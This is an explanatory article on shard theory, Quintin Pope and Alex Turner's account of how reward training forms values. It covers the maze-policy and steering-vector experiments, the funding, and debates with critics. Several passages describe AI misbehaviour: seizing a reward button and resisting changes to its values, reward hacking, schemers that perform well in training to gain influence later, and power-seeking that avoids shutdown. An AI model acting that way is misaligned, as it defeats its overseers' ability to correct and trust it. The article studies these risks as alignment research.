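# Shard theory and the work of Quintin Pope and Alex Turner

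## Who developed shard theory, and what problem it addressed

Shard theory is an account of how values form in people and in AI systems that learn from reward. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in 2022 in a series of online essays. Both work on AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend. They asked what values a system will develop if people train it with rewards. They answered that reward builds up many separate influences on decisions, which they named shards, rather than a single goal. Each shard is most active in situations like those in which it led to reward.

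### Training by reward

Builders can use reinforcement learning (RL) to train a robot to put away trash. A neural network, called the robot's policy, turns each camera image into a movement of the wheels or the arm. The network's internal numbers, called weights, start out random, and so do the movements. Whenever a piece of trash lands in the bin, the builders' software sends a reward, such as the number 1, and a training algorithm changes the weights so that the movements leading up to the reward become more likely in similar circumstances. After many thousands of rounds, the robot reliably puts trash in the bin.

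The algorithm needs some way to decide what to strengthen. In the minute before the wrapper hit the bin, the robot recognized a wrapper, drove up to it, closed its gripper and perhaps also swung its camera to the left for no reason. Credit assignment is the part of learning that settles which of these gets the benefit. One of the simplest textbook rules is:

Δθ = α · R · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ is the weights, and πθ(a | s) is the probability the policy gives action a when it observes s. R is the reward that followed, and α is a small constant that sets the step size. The last term is the direction that moves the weights to make that action more likely, so the reward scales the step. The update also makes the pointless camera swing more likely, but that swing comes before reward no more often than a swing to the right does, so over many trials the effects roughly cancel.

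A capable robot also needs a world model, an internal representation of how things are and what its actions will cause. For example, it needs to know that wrappers slide when nudged and that the bin is behind the kitchen door. Reward alone provides little information for learning all this. David Udell argued in *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) that the most intelligent RL systems will therefore also train by predicting their own observations. Today's language models fit this description, since they learn mostly by predicting text and developers add a smaller amount of RL afterwards.

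Suppose the AI's world model improves enough to include the training setup. In Turner's version of the example, from *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI knows that pressing a certain button triggers the reward. Will it leave the trash and press the button?

Alignment researchers usually split the general problem in two. Outer alignment means choosing a good training objective. "One point per item in the bin" is a poor one, since the robot could empty the bin and fill it again. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue the objective its designers chose. If the scoring is faultless but every piece of trash in training happens to be a shiny wrapper, the policy may learn to pursue shiny things. In a new house, it would then throw out the jewelry. The designers could not have detected this from the training scores, because both goals produced the same behavior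 in training.

### The view Pope and Turner opposed

Udell named two rival accounts of what such a system learns. In the first, the trained agent always ends up pursuing reward, so a clever enough trash robot would seize the button and defend it. In the second, the agent learns to pursue only one stand-in for reward, such as shininess. In both accounts, a capable agent has a single fixed goal and maximizes it everywhere, and a small error in the goal can have very large consequences. Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, calls these the "classical" arguments. They focus on what *the* goal of an AI will be, and he says he has never heard a good reason to assume there is just one.

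He had worked within that picture himself. His doctorate in computer science, from Oregon State University, dealt with the theory of RL, and its best-known product is a formal definition of power:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

A state s is scored by averaging over reward functions R drawn at random from some distribution. For each R, V\* is the total reward that the best possible policy would collect from s onward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The score is the rescaled average of V\* minus the reward for s itself, which the agent gets whatever it does next. A state scores high if an agent there could do well under many different reward functions. A state where a trash robot's power has been cut scores low, because the robot can't bin wrappers or do anything else. Turner and his co-authors proved that in environments with certain symmetries,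 including many where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The NeurIPS machine learning conference accepted the paper as a spotlight in 2021.

The theorem concerns optimal policies, which maximize reward by definition, and does not address whether training produces such policies. Shard theory was in part a correction of Turner's own earlier work. He wrote in October 2024 that these papers had treated reward as the agent's goal, and that he sometimes fantasized about retracting the main one so that it would stop misleading people about what RL training produces.

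It is less clear how many other people were making the mistake. Turner maintains that prominent thinkers confidently held the mistaken view in 2022. At least one experienced reader replied at the time that Turner had greatly overstated the point and that fewer people were making the mistake than he thought, including among ordinary RL researchers.

### The two researchers and Team Shard

Pope came to the subject from language processing. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* (2024), he earned a first degree in physics and applied mathematics at Rochester and began graduate study at Oregon State in the fall of 2019, worried that AI was heading for a bad outcome. He and his supervisor, Xiaoli Fern, studied how a text classifier produces its ratings, for example by finding the smallest edits to a film review that would change the rating from positive to negative. The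 work led to a conference paper in 2021 and made him less worried. By 2022, Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which summarized the theory in *The Shard Theory of Human Values*.

Turner dates their joint work from February to December 2022 and describes it as a blend of psychology, neuroscience and AI. They drew on psychology because people are the only generally intelligent reward-trained learners anyone can study. Pope gave a further reason in a 2023 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about research on AI risk. Human values have many features that nobody has listed, so Pope would rather copy the process that forms them. He compared this to copying a painting without knowing which of its features matter. A photograph will match the colors more exactly, but a second painter will also reproduce the brush texture and the smell of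 the paint, which nobody thought to measure. Filan objected that a camera is easier to get than a skilled painter and gives finer control. Pope agreed that the analogy fails there, but replied that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, already produces working systems and that no more tightly engineered alternative does.

A small group formed around them that summer in SERI MATS, a program in Berkeley that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors for about eight weeks. Their nominal mentor was John Wentworth, an independent alignment theorist. Udell's *Team Shard Status Report* (August 2022) lists him, Michael Einhorn and Pope as the core team, with a looser group around them. Charles Foster and Logan Smith joined Pope and Turner in writing the main series. Discussion took place on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment theory first appears, and on a Discord server.

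The team planned to explain the theory, register its predictions in advance and test them on RL agents. One test used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs through levels to reach a coin. The researchers would place a trained agent in unfamiliar levels and see whether it went out of its way only for coins or also for things that had accompanied coins in training. Shard theory predicted that it would pursue all of those things as well. Udell wrote that an agent that wanted only the coin would come very close to refuting the theory. But other researchers had already shown that a CoinRun agent may ignore the coin and run to the right-hand end of the level, where the coin had been during training. The team admitted in the comments that it had not taken proper account of this result, and said it was switching to text adventures played by language models.

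Udell also described an agent that OpenAI had trained to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools. When Karolis Ramanauskas gave the agent a full stack of diamonds at the start, it began punching trees and making basic tools, as though it valued these intermediate steps for their own sake. This is weak evidence, as Udell said, because OpenAI had also rewarded those steps, and the agent was clumsy enough that it may just have been flailing.

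### The posts of 2022

The series *Shard Theory* (2022), by Pope, Turner and colleagues, contains twelve posts, most of them by Turner. These are the main ones by date, along with Udell's separate overview:

- **July:** *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner)
- **July:** *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment* (Turner and Pope)
- **July:** *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner)
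- **August:** *Shard Theory: An Overview* (Udell)
- **August:** *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI: inner alignment* (Pope)
- **September:** *The shard theory of human values* (Pope and Turner), the central statement
- **September:** *Understanding and avoiding value drift* (Turner)
- **October:** *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner)
- **November:** *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (Turner and Garrett Baker)
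- **December:** *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (Turner)

### Who paid for the work

Much of the documented money came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that makes many small grants for AI safety. It had already given Turner $30,000 in 2020 for his work on power-seeking and another $30,000 in 2021 for work on avoiding side effects. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, the fund's report on the following period, list these grants to people and programs connected with shard theory:

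| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Alex Turner | $31,500 | Twelve-month supplement to his Berkeley fellowship |
| June 2022 | SERI MATS | $316,000 | The mentoring program as a whole |
| September 2022 | Logan Smith | $40,000 | Six months on how outer reward schedules form inner values |
| October 2022 | David Udell | $100,000 | One year of explanatory and conceptual work with Team Shard |
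| March 2023 | Turner and team | $115,411 | Changing a policy network's motivations by controlling its internal decision-influences |
| April 2023 | Alex Turner | $220,000 | One-year stipend for shard theory and for study of the inner workings of RL systems |

The fund had approved the last of these but not yet paid it when the report came out. A later note from the same grantmakers, AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Alexander Turner*, dates the award to January 2023 and credits it with one finished paper.

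Oliver Habryka, who evaluated Turner's grants, wrote that he disagreed quite strongly with the direction of most of Turner's alignment research and did not feel that excited about shard theory. He still thought the grants were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years. Turner kept getting more insight out of approaches Habryka had expected to be fruitless, and Habryka thought it especially important to encourage work that showed him to be at least partly wrong.

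Pope won a $50,000 first prize in the 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. His essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the idea that human evolution gives reason to expect an AI's abilities to advance suddenly without its values keeping up.

### Why the theoretical writing stopped

The series ended in December 2022 with much of the theory unwritten. Turner has said that he got stuck and burned out before he could get past the introductory material. Some readers told him that everyone already knew these ideas, or that they had thought of them long ago, but he felt that they had not understood them. He also thought he was failing to get his intuitions across. One of the basic suspicions behind the theory was that real trained systems develop several goals that different situations activate. He had not yet checked this, so further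 theorizing seemed less important.

Turner gave similar reasons in his 2024 retrospective. AI was moving quickly, he wanted to have a concrete effect, and he was tired of arguing on LessWrong. Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had also persuaded him that arguing online achieves little. As Turner remembers it, Critch advised him to do something that other people don't know how to do, and to mention the theory when they ask how he did it. Turner still considered shard theory broadly correct in 2024, but he wished he had called it a "frame" and set out its claims as explicit propositions, which are easier to criticize. He thought a formal version was possible, but nobody had produced one, so critics and defenders have had to work from informal essays.

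The work became mainly experimental in January 2023. Turner studied a network that steers a mouse through mazes and found that he could change where the mouse went by altering the network's activations as it ran. He then applied the method to language models with a new group of MATS trainees. Pope also moved toward practical work, and by mid-2023 he was leading a project to automatically detect how further training changes a language model's behavior, including changes nobody had thought to look for. When Filan asked him why shard theorists were not trying to reproduce something like a human childhood in a machine, Pope answered that the standard recipe of prediction plus some RL was already close to what the theory recommends, which left him doing much the same research as others who work on aligning existing systems.

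The Discord server was less active by then because most of the projects had moved to a private MATS workspace. The name Team Shard passed to the trainees Turner mentors, later with Alex Cloud as co-mentor. By November 2023 Turner was a research scientist on Google DeepMind's scalable alignment team. He resigned in 2026, as he explained in *Why I left Google DeepMind*.

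## How shards form and steer decisions

Pope and Turner worked out their theory for people first and then extended it to AI. They start from three assumptions about the brain, which they owe largely to another alignment researcher, Steven Byrnes:

- The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that handles most perception and thought, starts out locally random. Genes lay out its regions, but a person has to learn nearly all of the detailed circuits inside them.
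- The brain learns by predicting its own senses. It guesses what it will see, hear and feel next and corrects itself when the guess is wrong, which gradually builds a world model. Machine learning researchers call this self-supervised learning.
- The brain also does reinforcement learning. Inborn circuits release a reward for a few simple things, such as sugar on the tongue, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts and movements that led up to it.

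Pope said on AXRP that genes supply the cortex's "initialization", the state of a network before training, and that this state contains little information about behavior. He acknowledged that genes specify some circuits elsewhere in the brain that directly produce behavior.

### What genes cannot specify

If people learn most of their circuits, then genes can't easily specify what people care about. In 2022, Turner compared the genome to a team of engineers who want to build an AI that values trees. The AI will eventually have a concept of a tree, but before training nobody knows where in the network it will form or how the network will encode it. So the engineers can't write a program in advance that reads the AI's estimate of the number of trees and rewards it accordingly.

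The genome faces the same difficulty with a concept like death. It can attach a circuit to the nerve cells of the retina, because those are in a predictable place, and that circuit could release reward at the sight of a cute face. But Turner inferred that the genome can't build a circuit that fires exactly when someone is thinking about death, or about cheating on a partner. He argued that a circuit couldn't rely on finding such concepts in the same part of every brain, because people blind from birth develop very different functional areas. A circuit looking for the concept of a person in the usual place would miss it in them, and they would then lack whatever concern for others the circuit was supposed to produce.

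He concluded that fear of death, concern for friends and most biases come from learning guided by simple rewards, but he has since become less sure. In 2022 his estimate of the chance that genes can pick out several such mental events varied between 3% and 8%. He raised it to 30% in October 2024 because of gradient routing, a new training method that lets developers decide roughly where in a network something is learned. Genes may be able to do something similar.

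### From a reflex to a plan

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who likes juice. At first the baby has only reflexes and more or less random movements. One movement happens to bring a juice pouch to its mouth, the sugar triggers a reward, and credit assignment strengthens what the brain was just doing. The baby then grabs a pouch when one is right in front of it, which is hardly more than a reflex.

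Meanwhile, the baby's brain is learning to predict its surroundings. It comes to represent the pouch as an object that looks different from different angles and continues to exist when the baby turns away. This representation is active just before each reward, so credit assignment links it to grabbing. The baby now reaches for the juice itself rather than for a particular pattern of color in the middle of its view.

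The baby then begins to plan in a crude way. If the pouch is behind the baby, turning around brings it into view and triggers the older habit, and the reward that follows strengthens the turning too. Over time the baby learns to crawl to the kitchen or fuss at an adult, and its world model lets it consider such actions before trying them.

Similar rewards have built up this growing collection of influences, which is the juice shard. Pope and Turner use "value" to mean any context-dependent influence on decision-making, so wanting a donut counts as well as loving a friend. CHAI gives friendship as an example. A friend's smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet up or tell a joke. These thoughts develop into a friendship shard.

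Turner wrote that most shards pursue goals only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does. They have no world models of their own, and by default they don't plan. They all influence one shared planner, a process Pope and Turner call "bidding". An active juice shard pushes the planner in ways that have made juice-getting plans more likely in the past, for example by calling up a memory of where the juice was. If thinking of the fridge has never helped, the shard has no particular tendency to bring the fridge to mind.

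The bids favor plans that the world model predicts will lead to juice, rather than plans that lead to the reward signal, because the baby had no concept of its reward circuitry when the shard formed. Turner's wider argument that reward is not the agent's goal builds on this point.

### An illustration of bidding

Pope and Turner give no rule for how bids combine, so the following rule and its numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that a child is choosing between getting juice and going to see a friend, and that the chance of each plan follows this formula:

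P(plan) ∝ exp(Σ activation × bid)

Each plan's score is the exponential of a sum, which adds up every shard's activation multiplied by its bid for that plan. Dividing the score by the total for all plans gives the plan's probability. Suppose the juice shard bids 1 for the juice plan and 0 for the friend plan, and the friend shard does the reverse. With juice in view, the juice shard's activation is 2.5 and the friend shard's is 1, so the juice plan's probability is e^2.5 / (e^2.5 + e^1), or 82%. With the juice out of sight, the child's shards and their bids stay the same, but the juice shard's activation falls to 0.5. The juice plan's probability drops to 38%, so the child is now more likely to choose the friend plan.

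If the options also include taking the juice to the friend's house, both shards bid 1 for that plan. It gets 69% when juice is in view and still gets 51% when juice is out of sight. A planner that works this way will tend to find plans that satisfy several shards at once, so the child may seem to have one well-organized set of goals.

A different rule would make the child behave differently. Neuroscientists describe something like bidding in the lamprey, a jawless fish. Separate brain regions for tracking prey, fleeing and so on send signals of varying strength to the striatum, which lets only the strongest through. If that rule governed the original two-way choice, the child would always go for juice when it was in view and never when it wasn't. So the theory makes few exact predictions until someone specifies the rule.

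Pope said on AXRP that values can affect both which plans come to mind and how a person ranks them afterward. Someone who wants to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her out. It doesn't occur to them that an explosion would also remove her from the building, so they never have to reject the idea.

### What the theory explains in people

Many people would ruin a good pair of shoes to pull a drowning child out of a pond, yet don't send the price of the shoes to save a child overseas. According to shard theory, this is because the rewards that built up their concern for others mostly came when someone was in front of them. The child in the pond therefore activates the shard for helping others much more strongly than a charity's appeal does. But an inborn instinct to help people nearby would lead to the same behavior, so the example is only weak evidence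 for shard theory over that alternative.

The theory also has an account of self-control. Someone who is trying to eat better may walk the long way around a supermarket to avoid the sweets aisle. Their concern for health is active while they plan the route, and their world model predicts that they'll buy chocolate if they see it. One shard thus keeps another from becoming active by influencing where the person goes. The desire for chocolate misses a chance for further reward, so over the years shards that involve planning ahead should gain influence over those that don't. A person whose single fixed goal already weighed health against pleasure would have less reason to take the detour.

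The theory has a harder time explaining the sunk cost bias, people's tendency to stick with a losing course because of what they have already put into it. Turner argues that genes can't build a detector for sunk costs, so people presumably learn this bias. But pigeons show it too, and Pope and Turner conceded that this is evidence against their theory. Because pigeons and people grow up in very different surroundings, a bias they share probably has an inborn source, unless learning itself tends to produce it in both.

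### The objection from heritability

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in October 2022 that shard theory comes too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. His evidence was heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is due to genetic differences. He cited an analysis of 2,748 papers on twins, covering 17,804 traits, in which the average heritability was 49% and the family that people grew up in typically had a negligible effect. Researchers have also found genetic influence on values, including political values (about 40% heritable), food preferences, religiosity and moral intuitions.

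Miller added that if genes only set up a few simple rewards before birth, their influence should fade as experience accumulates. Instead, it often grows, as with the heritability of intelligence, which rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. He also thought the argument about inaccessible concepts would wrongly rule out other things genes do. They build a heart without having to locate a finished one, and he saw no reason they should have to locate a finished concept of death.

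Pope replied that he would have guessed a heritability of about 50% for values anyway. The theory is about how genes influence values, and it allows for many ways. People can inherit different reward circuits, so that sugar or company is more rewarding for some than for others, as well as differences in how their brains learn. He argued that breeders could only have produced tame foxes if foxes already differed genetically in what they found rewarding. Turner made a similar point about mathematical ability, which is heritable although genes presumably contain no mathematics.

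I think Pope's answer about age is the best of these replies in substance, because reward circuits keep working throughout life, which turns Miller's evidence against him.

An untrained RL agent acts at random, and its reward function shapes its behavior more as training goes on, so genes that act through reward should also affect behavior more with age.

Miller and Turner ended up agreeing on most points. Heritability figures show that genes matter but not how, so they are consistent with both an inborn and a learned fear of death. But Pope said that the theory rules out only extreme genetic determinism and doesn't strongly predict any particular level of heritability, so this large body of evidence can do little to confirm the theory either.

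### Nine theses and a missing definition

In December 2022 Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher outside the team, condensed the theory into nine theses. In simplified form, they are:

1. Agents behave like collections of shards.
2. Shards mostly concern things in the agent's world model, such as juice, and not raw sensations or reward.
3. Active shards bid for plans in ways that RL has shaped.
4. The reward function is a poor guide to what a trained agent pursues.
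5. Shards that act strategically toward a goal will take control from the rest.
6. An agent's final values depend heavily on the path its training took and relatively little on the design of its network.
7. Trainers can reliably shape those values by changing which rewards they give and when.
8. Alignment researchers need not treat it as a separate problem that agents learn goals other than the training objective.
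9. The theory is a good account of how human values form.

Chan sympathized with much of this and praised the team's ambition. He mainly objected that nobody had defined a shard precisely or given a procedure for finding one. Even with a complete description of a neural network, he would not know how to pick out its shards, and he couldn't identify them in himself either. This is a serious gap because, without a test, one can explain almost any choice after the fact by supposing that the right shard was active.

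Chan also doubted that trainers could control values as reliably as the seventh thesis requires. Researchers had trained several copies of a tiny network on the same arithmetic problems, with different random starting weights. All of them learned to add, but they used different internal components, and the number of components ranged from three to five. If starting weights matter this much in such a simple case, the choice of rewards may not settle what a large system comes to value. Chan called this mainly an empirical question and suggested looking for shards inside small RL agents.

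### The maze experiment

Turner and collaborators studied such an agent in 2023. Other researchers, led by Lauro Langosco, had trained the agent, a network with 3.5 million weights, to move a mouse through mazes on a screen. It earned a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. It trained on 100,000 mazes, all with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the researchers later put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead.

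Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, asked whether the maze itself determined which of the two would win. They collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model using three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even when the number of steps along the path was the same. A mouse that cared only about the length of the path would ignore the straight-line distance, so seeing cheese nearby seems to activate the pull toward it, much as seeing juice does for the baby.

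The team then looked inside the network. About halfway through, it has 128 grids of numbers, called channels, each corresponding roughly to a map of the maze. The researchers inspected the channels by eye and found 11 with high values where the cheese was. To test whether these channels affected behavior, they replaced the values with ones from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had cheese in a different place, compared with only 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

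They could also move the mouse's target by hand. Setting one number out of 32,768 to a high value often sent the mouse toward the matching part of the maze, as if the cheese were there. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found. It was hard to get the mouse to visit some places with any edit, especially places far from the route to the top-right corner.

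In another test, the researchers ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and recorded the difference in its activations. Subtracting this "cheese vector" while the mouse was moving made it much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the mouse there, but subtracting it had no effect. When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector together, they got both effects. This is some evidence that the tendencies to seek the cheese and the corner are partly separate inside the network, as one would expect of two shards.

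The experiment shows that RL can produce a network with more than one goal-like tendency, that the surroundings affect which tendency prevails, and that people can find and alter part of the mechanism. It doesn't show that this is typical. The team chose this network because it was already known to ignore the cheese at times, so finding competing tendencies didn't confirm a surprising prediction. Their statistical model got more than one maze in six wrong. They found mostly similar behavior in over a dozen related networks, but all had the same design and played the same game. A mouse that reacts to a picture of a maze also gives little information about how shards would bid for long plans in a system with a rich world model.

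### Steering vectors in language models

The subtraction trick carried over to language models. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, used it on GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI had released in 2019. They ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and recorded the activations at one layer. The difference between the two is a steering vector, which they added while the model was processing an unrelated prompt:

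h′ = h + c · (h₊ − h₋)

Here h is the model's ordinary activation at that layer, h₊ and h₋ are the activations for the two contrasting prompts, and c sets the strength. The method needs no further training. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of the model's continuations that contained wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. The same vector hardly changed how well the model completed nearly 30,000 factual sentences.

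Users of the method had to find a workable strength and layer, some vectors failed, and the team didn't test the effect on reasoning. In a separate test on a larger model called OPT, steering made the text less toxic but also less fluent.

Turner and colleagues speculated that a steering vector changes the model's "currently active mixture of goals and priorities". That would fit shard theory well, but it isn't needed to explain the wedding result. A model can represent the topic of weddings as a direction in its activations without having any goal related to weddings, and strengthening that direction would still make the model write about them. The work has lasted better as a technique than as evidence about values. Research on steering has continued, and *How Far Can You Steer?* (November 2026) examines the trade-off between steering a model's behavior and preserving its abilities.

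### How consistent are language models' preferences?

A more direct approach is to ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and check whether its choices are consistent. They are consistent if some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, gives the chosen outcome in every pair the higher number. No such function exists for someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea.

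*Utility Engineering* (2025) applies this idea to language models across a wide range of scenarios and finds that more capable models had more coherent preferences. The paper treats these preferences as value systems that emerged without anyone designing them, and warns that adjusting a model's outward behavior may not be enough to control them.

Shard theory allows for growing coherence because it expects strategic shards to take over, although a bundle of competing influences might at first be expected to give inconsistent answers. Consistent answers within one setting also fit both a single goal and many shards. As long as the activations stay fixed, the sum inside the exponential is itself a utility function, with some randomness in the choices. In the juice illustration, someone would find a steady preference for the friend if they questioned the child only when the juice was out of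 sight, and a steady preference for juice if they asked only when it was in view. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to give a model the same choices in very different situations, such as in the middle of a long coding task or after an emotional conversation, and see whether its ranking changes.

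## What reward does to an agent in training

In training, reward is a number that the software uses to change the agent's weights. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner suggested calling it a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" brings to mind something pleasant that any agent would want.

### One update in numbers

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, A and B. It gives each action a raw score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula as in the juice illustration. Both logits start at 0, so each action has a 50% chance. The agent happens to take A, and the training software applies the textbook policy-gradient rule from the trash robot example: learning rate (α) × reward × gradient of the log probability of the action taken.

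To keep the example small, let the two logits be the only weights. The gradient for A's logit is 1 minus A's probability, or 0.5, and the gradient for B's logit is minus B's probability, or −0.5. With a learning rate of 1, the results are:

| Reward for A | New logits (A, B) | New chance of A |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5, 0.5 | 27% |
| 0 | 0, 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5, −0.5 | 73% |
| 2 | 1, −1 | 88% |

The reward sets the size and direction of the policy update. The policy doesn't need to perceive or represent the reward. Doubling the learning rate would change this policy exactly as much as doubling a reward does, but nobody expects an agent to want a high learning rate.

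Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, but in November 2022 he added a correction saying that this isn't true in general of policy-gradient methods. Reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The weights tend to change in whatever way most easily has that effect, which may involve a different computation from the one that produced the action. For example, a robot might pick up a wrapper because of its shape, but the update might make it more responsive to shininess. This makes it harder to predict an agent's values from what it was doing when it received the reward.

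### Three claims in one title

Turner later separated three claims in the essay:

- Reward is not the agent's goal by definition.
- Reward functions, in realistic settings, don't represent goals. A reward of 1 for binned trash is part of a reinforcement schedule and doesn't express how good it is for trash to be in the bin.
- Agents trained with RL won't mainly pursue the reward signal.

The arithmetic supports the first two claims. But someone could accept both and still expect training to produce agents that seek reward, so the third claim needs its own argument. Turner defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward when it can either get reward or complete the task, but not both. In his example, such an agent would rather have the reward from eating pizza than the pizza.

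Turner argued that reward mostly strengthens thoughts about the world, because those are the thoughts an agent has while it works. Someone who enjoyed a pizza with friends had probably been thinking that the shop was nearby and the evening would be fun. If they had been thinking about their reward circuitry, credit assignment would have strengthened those thoughts too, and they might have moved toward caring about reward itself. He saw no more reason to expect such thoughts early in training than to expect a robot in a blue room to put away trash for the sake of blue walls.

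An agent that already cares about tidying up trash also has a reason to leave the reward button alone, because it can predict that pressing the button will make it more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to tidy up. Pope added that the AI might still seize the button to stop anyone from changing its values, which would be a form of power-seeking and just as worrying for people.

Some RL algorithms are proven to reach the policy that collects the most reward. Turner replied that these proofs assume an agent explores far more than any real agent does. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. If the proofs applied to people, everyone would eventually be drawn to an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world.

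People complicate his argument, though. He accepted that some people care about reward for its own sake, and he expected capable RL agents to care about it too, as a weaker, secondary value. In a footnote he guessed that most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. He didn't think pleasure was the same thing as the brain's reward signal, but the example suggests that the distinction between valuing a thing and valuing its reward is less clear in people than the essay's argument requires.

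### Does training select for reward-seekers?

Turner argued that although training keeps what scores well, it need not produce agents that want to score well. He compared it to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, though few people make that their goal. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favors agents that seek reward, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red objects.

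Lawrence Chan replied that this depends on how narrow the training is. Red objects may correlate with reward in one game, but hardly anything except reward itself correlates with reward across tasks as varied as mazes, sonnets and computer programs. He argued that as developers train AIs on more kinds of tasks, an agent that pursues an imperfect proxy for reward does worse than one that pursues reward directly. Turner had partly anticipated this argument, writing that in broad training every task might strengthen reward-focused thinking, while each task-specific habit would be strengthened only on its own task.

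Steven Byrnes objected that developers don't want reward hacking (getting high scores by cheating) and will choose training methods that avoid it. Chan answered that developers have to judge the result by some second measure, so the whole process selects for doing well on both.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025) puts these arguments into one framework. A motivation gains influence to the extent that the behavior it causes leads training to strengthen it. Three very different kinds of AI can do equally well by this standard:

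- A reward-seeker wants the reward.
- A schemer wants something later on, such as a world full of paperclips, and performs well in training so that it will have influence once people put it to use.
- A patchwork of narrower motivations, each active in some situations, adds up to high-scoring behavior.

The patchwork of motivations is close to what shard theory predicts. It has no ready-made motivation for a new kind of task, while a reward-seeker only needs to work out what scores well, so training on many new tasks should shift influence toward the reward-seeker. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward function, in which case one motivation for each might be enough.

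Training also stops well short of perfect scores. Many current models probably finish RL without trying some of the cheats that would have earned reward. An AI that gets caught at a cheat a few times early on may never try a subtler version that would have succeeded. If early events matter that much, the final values depend on the order of training and the framework is of little use, as the post acknowledges. A large part of the dispute is therefore about how much the path of training matters, which is an unsettled empirical question.

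### Agents that plan

In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards its actions receive. A model-based method also learns to predict the results of actions, and can then search for the plan with the highest predicted reward. A system that does this targets reward by design. The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable possibility. Turner agreed that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but didn't think real systems trained by RL become more like it as they improve.

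One critic on LessWrong considered the limitation fatal. He argued that people are model-based learners and that a language model trained to imitate them inherits their way of planning, so both will optimize reward if they are smart and knowledgeable enough. Another reader replied that he was human and would not leave his family to spend his life in a machine that supplied pleasant experiences.

The type of training algorithm doesn't determine whether an agent will pursue reward. A model-free method can produce a policy that plans to get reward, and an agent that plans can pursue other goals. Language models blur the line between model-free methods and planning, because developers commonly train them with policy-gradient methods, which are model-free, after the models have already learned from text how to plan.

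### Growing an agent that values diamonds

If reward is a tool for shaping an agent, it doesn't have to express what people want. For this reason, Turner rejected the usual split between outer and inner alignment. He considered both extremely hard and unnecessary. He wanted to ask only how to grow good cognition inside the agent.

A flawed reward might be good enough for that. If a robot earns a point for each item it puts in the bin but never tries emptying and refilling the bin during training, the reward only strengthens tidying. Chan had some sympathy with this approach but still found the split useful, because it lets researchers improve human feedback without solving every other problem at once. He also thought a perfect objective might be unnecessary if the overseer stays smarter than the AI.

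Turner gave an example in October 2022. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had posed the problem of building an AI that maximizes the amount of diamond in the world, a target much simpler than human values. In Turner's plan, trainers reward a robot for getting to diamonds, so that it develops a diamond shard early. They then widen its training while keeping that shard involved in its decisions. Once the robot is smart enough to understand its training, it should protect its concern for diamonds, since a version without that concern would make fewer of them.

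Nate Soares of MIRI raised several objections:

- **Intelligence.** Training about diamonds doesn't teach a robot to think. If the trainers add tasks that do, the new rewards will also build up goals to do with understanding the world or using memory efficiently.
- **Stand-ins.** The robot may come to value glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds.
- **Reflection.** A smart agent will notice conflicts among its values, and nobody can say which ones will survive. Most people could not kill a hundred thousand others one at a time, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, such a person might decide to care more about distant victims or less about nearby ones.
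- **The target.** MIRI wanted to learn how to point an AI at one thing exactly. An AI that makes some diamonds while spending most of its resources on other goals would not show that.

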